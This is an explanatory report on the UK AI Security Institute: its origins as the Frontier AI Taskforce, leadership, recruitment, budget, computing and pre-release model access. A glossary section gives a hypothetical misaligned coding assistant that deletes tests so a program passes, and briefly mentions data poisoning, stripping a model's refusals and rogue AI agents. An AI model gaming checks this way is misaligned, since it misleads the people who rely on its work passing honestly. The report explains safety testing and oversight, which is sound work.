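# How the UK built AI research capacity inside government, from the Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

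## From a taskforce to a permanent institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's research organisation for advanced artificial intelligence. Its researchers and engineers test the most capable AI models, often before their public release, work on ways to make such models safer, and brief ministers on their findings. It grew out of a small team the government set up in April 2023 and has had four names. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when it moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government.

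It studies frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The best-known examples in 2023 were the models behind ChatGPT. The threshold rises with each generation, so a frontier model from 2023 is ordinary today.

### The problem as the founders put it

In the spring of 2023, a handful of companies were building AI systems that might help someone write malware or plan a biological attack, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had almost nobody who could check. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), in its first progress report, counted one frontier AI researcher at DSIT that June, among roughly 1,500 civil servants. Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, noted that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had recently said "there's no one in the government who could get it right", and responded that society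 could not let this be true.

Hogarth's second complaint was that AI companies were "marking their own homework" by testing their own models. A developer that finds its model dangerous has to delay and repair it, which gives outsiders a reason to discount its good results. He wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests. Hiring a consultancy might have met this complaint, but it would have done little about the first, since a ministry with no researchers cannot tell a good consultant's report from a bad one. The Taskforce therefore set out to hire researchers as government staff.

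### From April 2023 to the Cabinet Office

Ministers originally wanted the taskforce to build "sovereign" British capability and encourage wide adoption of AI. They first mentioned it in March 2023, in an update of the UK's foreign and security policy, and on 24 April Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave it £100 million and named it the Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model is an AI system that learns from huge volumes of text, images or other data and can then do many different tasks.) *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the government's press release that day, described the money as funding for computing infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services due within six months. Ministers also talked about safety, mostly as a way to make the public and business trust the technology enough to use it.

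The Taskforce's emphasis shifted toward safety when Hogarth was appointed chair on 18 June. He had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a key focus for the coming months would be safety research, in time for a global summit on AI safety that autumn. AI companies had already promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. On 7 September the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Hogarth said the name was changed because of the risks at the frontier.

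Sunak announced the Taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October and launched it on 2 November, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan (2023) described the change as a move into "a more permanent structure". Hogarth (2024), in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, attributed the decision to the summit, which had opened with demonstrations by the Taskforce. By his account, 28 countries signed a declaration that AI "poses significant risks", nine leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and ministers chose to "double down" on the team they had.

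The institute inherited only part of the Taskforce's job. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that it would take over the safety research and evaluations, while DSIT's policy staff would remain responsible for finding public-sector uses of AI and strengthening UK capability. The April announcement had put those two tasks first.

The body was renamed a second time on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, by then the Secretary of State, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better matched the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

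In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet of 22 July, other ministries took over the department's functions, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. The reorganisation also created an "AI Taskforce" to drive overall AI strategy, a different body from the 2023 taskforce.

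### What the institute is for

The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden, unforeseen advances in AI. It is hard to hold the institute to this mission because nobody can count the surprises it has helped avoid.

A year later the mission was worded more narrowly. In *Our First Year*, an anniversary post from November 2024, Ilott and Leung, the director and chief technology officer, wrote that it was to "equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". They listed three lines of work: the science of assessing models, support for safety research elsewhere, and common standards with other governments and with companies. The government's page for the AI Security Institute now describes the mission as giving governments a scientific understanding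 of AI risks. It adds that staff "develop and test mitigations", so the work includes finding ways to reduce risks as well as measuring them.

Ilott and Leung stressed that the institute's tests are not government safety certificates and that it never endorses a model as safe. It doesn't publish all its results, because some would help an attacker. The tests help inform a government about whether, when and how to intervene, but its ministers make the decision.

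### Who runs it and who answers for it

The Frontier AI Taskforce was constitutionally an ordinary part of a ministry, though Hogarth liked to call it a start-up inside government. It set out the chain of responsibility at the end of its first report. DSIT's permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, was the accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for the use of public money. DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament for the Taskforce's work. The Taskforce's spending appeared in DSIT's annual accounts and came under the usual Treasury controls, and its appointees had to follow the department's rules on conflicts of interest and on the jobs they could take after leaving. The chair reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State.

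In June ministers had promised the chair the "delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. In practice, Hogarth had direct access to the Prime Minister, but his budget was subject to the same controls as other government budgets.

The arrangement makes the testers independent of the companies but not of ministers, who have other business with those companies. The UK government's February 2025 press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced both the institute's new name and an agreement with the AI developer Anthropic on economic growth. This does not show that anyone has tried to influence a test result, but it does explain why Ilott and Leung spoke of needing "power and independence" when they welcomed the government's plan to give the institute a basis in statute. That plan had still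 produced no legal power to compel access to models when Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) reviewed progress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* in November 2026.

Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, was a venture investor, which raised the same worry about him personally. Before he started, he agreed to conditions that included selling his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them.

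The Taskforce also had an advisory board, separate from this chain of command, and announced its first seven members in September 2023. Two were prominent AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Three were national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Security officials therefore outnumbered AI researchers on the board almost a year and a half before the institute had "security" in its name. The other two members were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges and brought a public-service perspective, and the investor Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's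 joint representative for the summit, who was vice-chair.

A director handled day-to-day management. The first was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant whose previous job was running the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’* reported that the government said in November 2023 it would soon recruit a chief executive, but a year later Ilott was still signing as director. He became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* identified his successor as Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ.

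Beaumont went back to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had led the work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute while he was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, a post he held until July 2024. Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, had been head of safety in the original Foundation Model Taskforce. The institute wrote to Burnham on 30 November 2026, and its web page for the letter describes de Zoete and Burnikell as directors. Burnham had asked for the letter to be published, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that the institute had briefed him on the growing risks. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

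### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. In the simplest kind, testers ask a model several hundred questions, on chemistry for example, and count the right answers. Ilott and Leung stressed that no single test is enough, so the institute combines several methods.

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it to the public, and it depends on the developer's consent. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was evaluating the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that the institute gets access before deployment under voluntary agreements.

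In red-teaming, experts attack or probe a system to find its weaknesses. At the institute, a specialist in a particular threat may work through a realistic scenario with a model. A human uplift study measures how a model changes a person's performance on a task. Researchers set two groups of novices the same task, give only one group an AI assistant, and compare how well they do, much as in a clinical trial.

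Elicitation is the work on prompts, tools and training that brings out a model's full ability in a test. For example, a model that fails a programming task because it cannot run its own code may pass once it is given that tool. Weak elicitation therefore produces falsely reassuring results, and testers who report that a model cannot do something dangerous have to show that they tried hard to make it succeed.

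Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, or a company may monitor its customers' requests and close suspicious accounts. Testers can check whether a model contains harmful information and, separately, whether an ordinary user could obtain it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. For example, a hospital might argue that its appointment-booking assistant cannot expose medical records because the software has no connection to them, and cite access logs and the results of attempted break-ins as evidence. The argument would no longer hold if someone later changed the setting by connecting the assistant to the records.

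Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. A misaligned coding assistant asked to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests instead of fixing the program. AI control means limiting the harm a system could do if alignment has failed. For example, a firm could require a human engineer to approve each of the assistant's edits before it changes live software.

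### What "in-house" means

In-house capacity here means that the government employs people who can design a study, run it and interpret the result. They can still work with outside partners. Within its first 11 weeks, the Taskforce signed up several, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. By February 2024, Hogarth wrote, more than 20 partner organisations were helping the institute's own team to build tests.

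A government that employs its own researchers can question results that it would otherwise have to take on trust. If a contractor reported that a new model was poor at finding flaws in software, an official with no technical training could do little more than file the report. A staff researcher could ask how many attempts and which tools the model had, notice that the elicitation was weak, and rerun the test that afternoon, provided the government also had the computers and access to the model. The Frontier AI Taskforce understood this and made it a core goal to give its researchers the same resources for safety work as they would have at a leading AI company.

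The table gives the date of each change of name, leadership or ministry. For appointments, this is the date the news became public.

| Date | What changed | New name, holder or ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Name | Foundation Model Taskforce, in DSIT |
| 18 June 2023 | Chair | Ian Hogarth |
| 7 September 2023 | Name | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 7 September 2023 | Director | Oliver Ilott |
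| 2 November 2023 | Name | AI Safety Institute; Hogarth stays on as chair |
| 14 February 2025 | Name | AI Security Institute |
| Autumn 2025 | Director | Adam Beaumont (interim) |
| 22 July 2026 | Ministry | Cabinet Office |
| August 2026 | Director | Henry de Zoete |
| 23 September 2026 | Vice-chair | Jade Leung, previously chief technology officer |

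## Recruiting, paying and keeping researchers

The Taskforce's research team started with one doctoral student, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who paused his PhD in April 2023 to join DSIT after Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan recruited him. He was the only frontier AI researcher Hogarth found there that June, and he had three years of experience in the field. In its first progress report, the Taskforce credited him with influencing many of the government's early investments in AI safety.

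Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring together in July. One candidate told them they might get some good people but doubted they would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving", who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Hogarth told this story in the February 2024 report that announced Irving was joining.

The Frontier AI Taskforce said in its second progress report, from October 2023, that its hardest challenge was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. Pay in machine learning had risen sharply, and the leading companies also offered prestige and a chance to learn at the frontier of the field.

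### The first hires

By early September the Taskforce had researchers with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft, at the safety non-profits Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group. It recruited academics for senior scientific roles and let them keep their university posts. Yarin Gal, who ran a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director while remaining an associate professor there. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped to plan the research programme before the Bletchley summit in November.

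The Taskforce also brought in people on secondment. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who had founded the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, joined to develop tests of how frontier models affect society. Contractors covered other gaps.

These arrangements suited a team that had to show results at a summit within weeks. A professor who keeps a university job can start quickly and loses little if the new organisation fails. But the professor's attention is divided, and they will probably return to the university.

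The Taskforce then recruited openly, putting out a form for expressions of interest and posting two engineering jobs on LinkedIn. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the senior research engineer needed excellent knowledge of how to train, adapt, prompt or evaluate current models, and the senior software engineer would build tools for the team where off-the-shelf software was missing or not good enough. Word of mouth also helped. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth found that AI researchers he had never dealt with were telling their contacts to join.

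Jade Leung arrived from OpenAI that October. She had led its work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks), focusing on regulation, international agreements and safety procedures for future models. Her doctoral thesis was also about AI governance. Despite this policy background, she was the institute's chief technology officer by May 2024, which suggests that the job required understanding what governments and companies would do with a test result.

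Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford who had started collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up, joined as a research director in February 2024 to lead the work on AI's effects on society. By then the institute could use the researchers it had already hired to attract others, whereas the previous July it had been asking candidates to join before it had a team. Hogarth named Summerfield, Irving, Leung and Gal and encouraged any researcher who would love to work with them to apply.

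### Mission, access and £145,000

The Frontier AI Taskforce wrote in October 2023, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The mission was to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. The Taskforce offered researchers model access and computing power, and also influence, because their findings would go to ministers. The AI Security Institute's candidate page, *Apply to join AISI*, still emphasises influence, describing technical expertise "in the heart of government".

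Staff below the senior leaders at the AI Security Institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The newspaper reported that many of them had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A package of $2 million, about the least that "multimillion" can mean, is about ten times the institute's ceiling for these staff.

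That comparison applies only to people with such offers. For many university researchers, £145,000 would probably be a pay rise, and the institute's academic recruits may have given up less money than its recruits from industry. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the institute's red team, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Someone that young gives up a high salary but gets responsibility that a large company might not offer for years.

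In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and, as Research Professional News reported, urged the next government to keep empowering it to recruit the staff it needed. In its annual report and accounts, DSIT (2026) described a new unit for finding AI specialists and bringing them into government.

### Why Geoffrey Irving joined

Irving was the kind of researcher the institute was least likely to recruit. He had co-led a team at Google Brain that built neural networks to prove theorems, then led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. His best-known idea is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that the honest side has the advantage. He agreed to join in December 2023 and started in April 2024.

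In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons. First, he thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. Every known technical approach still had major problems to solve before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of them for years. He was hopeful about several approaches given enough time, but market pressure pushed companies to put speed ahead of caution. Second, he thought governments, if someone explained the risks and uncertainties to them, could help companies coordinate on safer choices.

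He also expected to have more effect at the institute than in a company's safety team. He argued that all safety work was short of people, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. He discussed the decision with many people, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety work inside an AI company also speeds up the company's progress on AI. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

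The essay appeared on the institute's website and ended by inviting applications, so Irving had little reason to dwell on the drawbacks. But he repeated the core of the argument on his own site two years later, when he was leaving and had less reason to promote the institute. In *Reflections on AISI* he called the institute his favourite job to date and wrote that his original reasons still held.

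None of Irving's reasons will attract a researcher who thinks the companies are already handling safety well. An employer that recruits on mission mostly gets people who already believe in it, and Irving was pleased that his colleagues uniformly took AI seriously. This is good for morale but a mild worry for an institute that is supposed to test neutrally, because staff who joined out of concern about AI may be quicker to see danger in an ambiguous result. Publishing test methods partly remedies this by letting people with other views check them.

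### An office in San Francisco

In May 2024 the institute announced it would open an office in San Francisco. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), also by Hogarth, the office was meant to help the institute work closely with the United States and "tap global talent" on both sides of the Atlantic.

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and many of the people the institute wanted to hire already lived nearby. An engineer there who took a job in London would have to take a large pay cut and move their family overseas. A local office removes the need to move, but does not by itself raise the pay.

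It is hard to tell how well this worked. The AI Security Institute's job board listed eight openings in October 2026, at least seven of them in London. One month's vacancies can't show how many people work in California, but they don't suggest that San Francisco had become a main route into the institute. Irving's case is also discouraging, because he wanted to move back to the Bay Area for family reasons and left the staff, even though a local office might have accommodated the move.

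### Counting the researchers

To show that the research team was growing, Hogarth added up its members' years of frontier AI experience and promised to hold the Taskforce accountable for the total. In February 2024 he was still calling this total the institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator.

The other measure is the number of researchers, for which the progress reports need to be supplemented with other sources. DSIT's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, an undated written answer to Parliament, gave the number as 14. It used the name Frontier AI Taskforce, so it dates from between September and early November 2023.

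| Date | Total years of frontier AI experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 September 2023 | over 50 | not given |
| Autumn 2023 | not given | 14 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | not given |
| January 2024 (years), February 2024 (researchers) | 168 | 23, with a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year |
| May 2024 | not given | over 30 |
| Year to March 2026 | not given | over 100 technical staff |

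If the two figures from early 2024 cover the same people, 168 years across 23 researchers comes to about seven years each, a respectable average for a young field. But such totals depend heavily on a few senior people. Hogarth credited Irving with eight years in machine learning, so Irving would add as much to the total as four engineers with two years each, although four engineers can build far more tests than one research director. If a researcher with ten years of experience leaves and three engineers with two years each arrive, the team grows by two people but its total experience falls by four years.

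Hogarth also never defined a year of frontier experience or said whether a part-time professor counted in full. If the total included Gal's whole career even though he worked only part of the week, it overstated the experience the Taskforce could draw on.

The researchers' combined experience grew by about 100 years in the seven weeks before the summit, then by 18 between November and January. The May 2024 report gave a headcount instead, and Hogarth did not explain the change. A headcount is easier to understand and to compare with a hiring target, which may be the whole reason, but the institute also stopped publishing the measure it had chosen just after its growth had slowed.

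In September 2023 the Taskforce said it planned to grow "by another order of magnitude". Measured by its researchers' combined experience, that meant reaching about 500 years. The institute would reach that total with just over 70 researchers averaging seven years each, or with a technical staff of 100 averaging five. It has probably met the goal, but it has not announced doing so.

Estimates of the institute's current size differ. In the annual accounts for the year to March 2026, DSIT's permanent secretary wrote that it had grown to over 100 technical staff, meaning researchers and engineers, and the institute uses the same figure. Two months before the accounts came out, The New York Times put the whole workforce at roughly 100. The institute also employs people in policy, strategy and operations, so both figures can't be exactly right. The official figure is more reliable because it comes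 from the institute's parent department in a document laid before Parliament, and the newspaper may have mistaken the number of technical staff for the total. The full workforce is therefore larger than 100, but neither source supports a claim that the institute employs "hundreds".

The official figure also describes the institute just before its best-known scientist and several of his colleagues left. More funding may raise the figure again. In October 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

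### Shares and second jobs

An institute that hires from AI companies and then tests their models faces conflicts of interest. A researcher who still holds shares in a former employer gains if its next model gets a good report. One who hopes to work for a company later has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Hogarth's agreement to sell his holdings in AI companies proved expensive. He was an early backer of Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, and he sold his stake after joining the government. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. By May 2026, The New York Times reported, it could soon be worth $900 billion, or 225 times as much, though new shares issued in between would have diluted his stake. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," Hogarth told the newspaper, but he still thought it was the right one.

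Everyone else came under DSIT's ordinary rules, which the department did not write for people whose former employers might multiply in value while they worked in government. Strict limits on later jobs would protect the institute's neutrality, but they would make it even harder to persuade someone who expects to return to industry to join for two years.

A related dispute reached Parliament in September 2026. Matt Clifford, who had been vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) inquiries, wrote to the AI minister that this created a "clear conflict of interest". She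 asked what assessment the government had made before it agreed, and whether any conflict would be too big to manage by having the person step out of particular decisions. Her letter was about ARIA and did not accuse the institute of anything. But the institute and AI companies recruit from the same small pool of people in Britain who understand frontier AI and know how government works.

### Who left

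Two senior people left within months of the summit. Krueger returned to academic work and advocacy after six months, roughly as long as an assistant professor on a short assignment might be expected to stay. The reasons for Rumman Chowdhury's exit are less clear. She ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, and the Taskforce had announced in October 2023 that she would join to work on AI's effects on society. In a report in early February, Hogarth wrote that she and the institute had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could focus on her other projects. He described the months after the summit as a time to consolidate the team around a core research plan. He also introduced Summerfield as the head of the societal work, so the gap was short.

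The losses of 2026 were bigger. Irving, by then chief scientist, announced that he was leaving to start a non-profit for alignment research but would continue to advise the institute. In mid-June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the institute's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, an alignment theory organisation, to form a non-profit called Sequent. The founders learned after the launch that a friend's start-up already had that name, and two weeks after the launch Irving announced that Sequent was now called Resolution.

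Resolution's founders included two other members of the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and Resolution said in its launch announcement that more of the team's researchers were joining. It planned a large office in Berkeley, with some staff working remotely from London and elsewhere, and wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* set out a base of $108 million from the philanthropic funder, plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution said its pay was well above the norms for non-profits and universities, though it would not match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff.

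This weakens the argument the institute could make to candidates in 2023, that it offered a mission even though companies paid more. Resolution also offers a safety mission, with better pay than most non-profits and probably less paperwork. Resolution also acknowledged that experienced researchers are scarce and that it might worsen the shortage by competing for the same people.

### Tours of duty

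Some of the staff who spoke to The New York Times described their time at the institute as a "tour of duty", a limited period of public service after a better-paid job. There is a good case for running a government laboratory this way, because people who would never choose a civil service career may agree to two years. They bring recent knowledge of how companies build models, which goes out of date quickly, and when they leave they take an understanding of government into the rest of the field. Tom Reed, for example, worked on pre-deployment testing at the institute, moved to the policy research centre GovAI, and now interviews researchers for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

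Turnover may also be lower than it looks from outside, because a chief scientist's departure makes the news and an engineer's four years of service do not. Leung is one senior hire who stayed. She came from OpenAI in 2023, advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI while she was chief technology officer, and was still at the institute in September 2026, when the Cabinet Office announced her promotion to vice-chair and a second role as security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

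But a tour of duty only works if somebody can take over at the end, which is much easier to arrange for an engineer than for a research leader. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he at first spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, and by the end spent 80% of it advising most of the institute's research teams. A new recruit can learn a test suite from its documentation, but it is much harder to hand over what a leader has learned from two years of conversations with ministers, foreign governments and a dozen kinds of specialist. Several people who knew his alignment work best left with him.

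Irving's reflections suggest why this team in particular was easy to lose. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that serious technical safety research belonged inside AI companies and that he was giving it up to advise on policy. He later called this "a bad take", because he found far more room for independent research than he had expected. He wrote that some of the institute's work is valuable because it happens inside the government, and some simply because the institute is independent and full of talented people. The second kind of work can move to a well-funded non-profit with little loss, but testing unreleased models and passing the results to the security services would be much harder to do from Berkeley.

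If that is right, the institute should worry less about overall turnover and more about turnover in teams whose work could be done outside government. Higher pay would help keep those researchers, but so would tying their research more closely to things only the institute can offer.

Irving wrote that bureaucratic friction inside government had fallen because each success won the institute more freedom to do things differently. He also appealed for experienced people to come and do his job. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was still inviting expressions of interest from research directors on its job board, and its alignment team was looking for someone to lead its work on the risks of AI agents. Irving had taken four months to start after he agreed to join. If his successor takes as long, the institute will have gone most of a year without a replacement for him.

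## Budget, computing power, model access and legal standing

A government research team can do little without computers to work on and unreleased models to test. In the summer of 2023, the Taskforce had £100 million, some borrowed computing capacity and a promise of model access from three AI companies. The institute has since found it much easier to get money and computing power. Its access to models is still fragile because it depends on the goodwill of the developers and, as events in 2026 showed, of the US government.

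### The budget

The £100 million that Sunak announced in April 2023 was start-up funding for the whole Foundation Model Taskforce, including public-service projects that the institute did not inherit, so the safety researchers had less than that to spend. When Sunak launched the institute that November, he committed to investing in safe AI development for the rest of the decade, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

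The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year on its website. The site doesn't specify the years, but it lists Beaumont as interim director and Irving as chief scientist, which dates the figure to between autumn 2025 and mid-2026.

The June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets several years ahead, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money came from £2 billion for AI, which Highways Magazine's *Spending review 2bn AI action plan* said would run from 2026-27 to 2029-30. If the institute's share covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million on the website. The review gave the institute stability, which helps with hiring, but probably no growth.

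In May 2026, The New York Times reported that the institute had £360 million in government backing, but did not say over what period. The figure is most likely a total starting in 2023. The original £100 million plus the Spending Review's £240 million comes to £340 million, and the original £100 million plus four years at £66 million comes to £364 million. Neither sum is official, but quoting £360 million as the annual budget would overstate it more than fivefold.

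The October 2026 Budget added £120 million to the Spending Review's £240 million. The total matches the newspaper's £360 million only by coincidence, since the newspaper printed its figure five months earlier. If the institute receives the new money by 2030, its funding for the four years will rise by half. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also listed £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

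| Sum | Announced or reported | Period |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | April 2023 | Start-up funding for the whole Taskforce |
| £66 million a year | Institute's website, 2025–26 | Each financial year |
| £240 million | June 2025 | 2026-27 to 2029-30, if it follows the wider AI package |
| £360 million | May 2026 | Probably a total from 2023 onwards |
| £120 million | October 2026 | On top of earlier allocations |

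These figures are all allocations and don't show what the institute spent. Researchers' salaries can account for only a small part of the £66 million. A hundred technical staff at the £145,000 ceiling would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and payroll taxes, less than a quarter of the total. The rest has to cover senior leaders, policy and operations staff, contractors, computing, and grants to outside researchers. The institute can mobilise more than £15 million for those grants.

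The institute's £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate used by The New York Times, is roughly nine times the $10 million or so that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive in 2026. The gap is striking, given that the United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The newspaper compared the American figure with £360 million, or about $480 million, which is 48 times as much but covers several years of British funding.

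### From borrowed machines to Isambard-AI

The Taskforce's first researchers borrowed computing capacity from the data science team at 10 Downing Street. Borrowed capacity is enough for simple tests. When a tester sends questions to a company's model over the internet, the model runs on the company's machines, so the tester needs little more than a laptop and somewhere to store the answers.

Other experiments need much more computing power. In October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce complained of a "compute divide" between industry and public-sector researchers, and gave large-scale interpretability experiments as an example of work that requires powerful hardware. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's answers by tracing the calculations inside it. They run the model on their own machines, record its internal activity over many thousands of prompts, and then alter parts of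 that activity to see how the answers change. A handful of processors is enough for a small model, but a large model needs more.

The Taskforce helped DSIT and the University of Bristol launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models. It was planned as the first part of the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing power. With a machine like this, researchers can study the inside of a large model, retrain one to remove its refusals, or train a series of models that differ in a single respect. Studies of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted text in a model's training data, need repeated training runs of this kind. The institute did one such study with Anthropic, which *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) described as the largest to date.

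The institute now has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing through the AI Research Resource and the government's programme for exascale machines, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. Priority matters because a tester with a week before a product launch can't wait for university research jobs to finish. The institute shares this computing with other users, so the £1.5 billion shouldn't be counted as part of its budget. The 2025 Spending Review funded a twentyfold expansion of the Research Resource.

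Even with a very large supercomputer, the institute can't run a model without its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret. Researchers can load an open-weight model, which anyone may download, onto Isambard-AI and do what they like with it, but they could do the same with Claude only if Anthropic gave them the weights. The experiments that benefit most from public computing power are therefore easiest to do on open models, which are usually less capable than the best closed ones.

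### Promises of access in 2023

At London Tech Week in June 2023, Sunak said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models (DailyAI, *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic*, 2023). That wording did not specify how long before release access would begin, or what form it would take, which could be anything from a chat window to the model weights. At the end of October, the Taskforce was still working with the companies to secure the access.

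In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had. He said the institute would work to have its tests ready to assess the next generation of models before their release in 2024. *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that often argues for stronger AI rules, named Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that had voluntarily committed to give pre-release access.

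### The 2024 reports, and Gemini 2.5 Pro

After the next generation of models arrived in 2024, Politico reported that most companies had not kept their promises. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, only Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute any time to test it first.

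Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Both objections were reasonable, since a developer may keep changing a model until days before launch, leaving outsiders no finished version to test, and ten governments running the same tests would waste time. But both difficulties were foreseeable in November 2023, when the companies made their promises. Politico's count is also hard to verify, because developers tend not to disclose unreleased models or who has seen them.

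Cooperation improved that year. In September 2024, Irving said in TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024) that it "behooves" the companies to work with the government, and that this pressure had already motivated many of them to cooperate. By November, the companies that had worked with the institute to test their most advanced models included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Ilott and Leung. The institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year, but it also tested models that were already public, so this isn't a count of pre-release tests.

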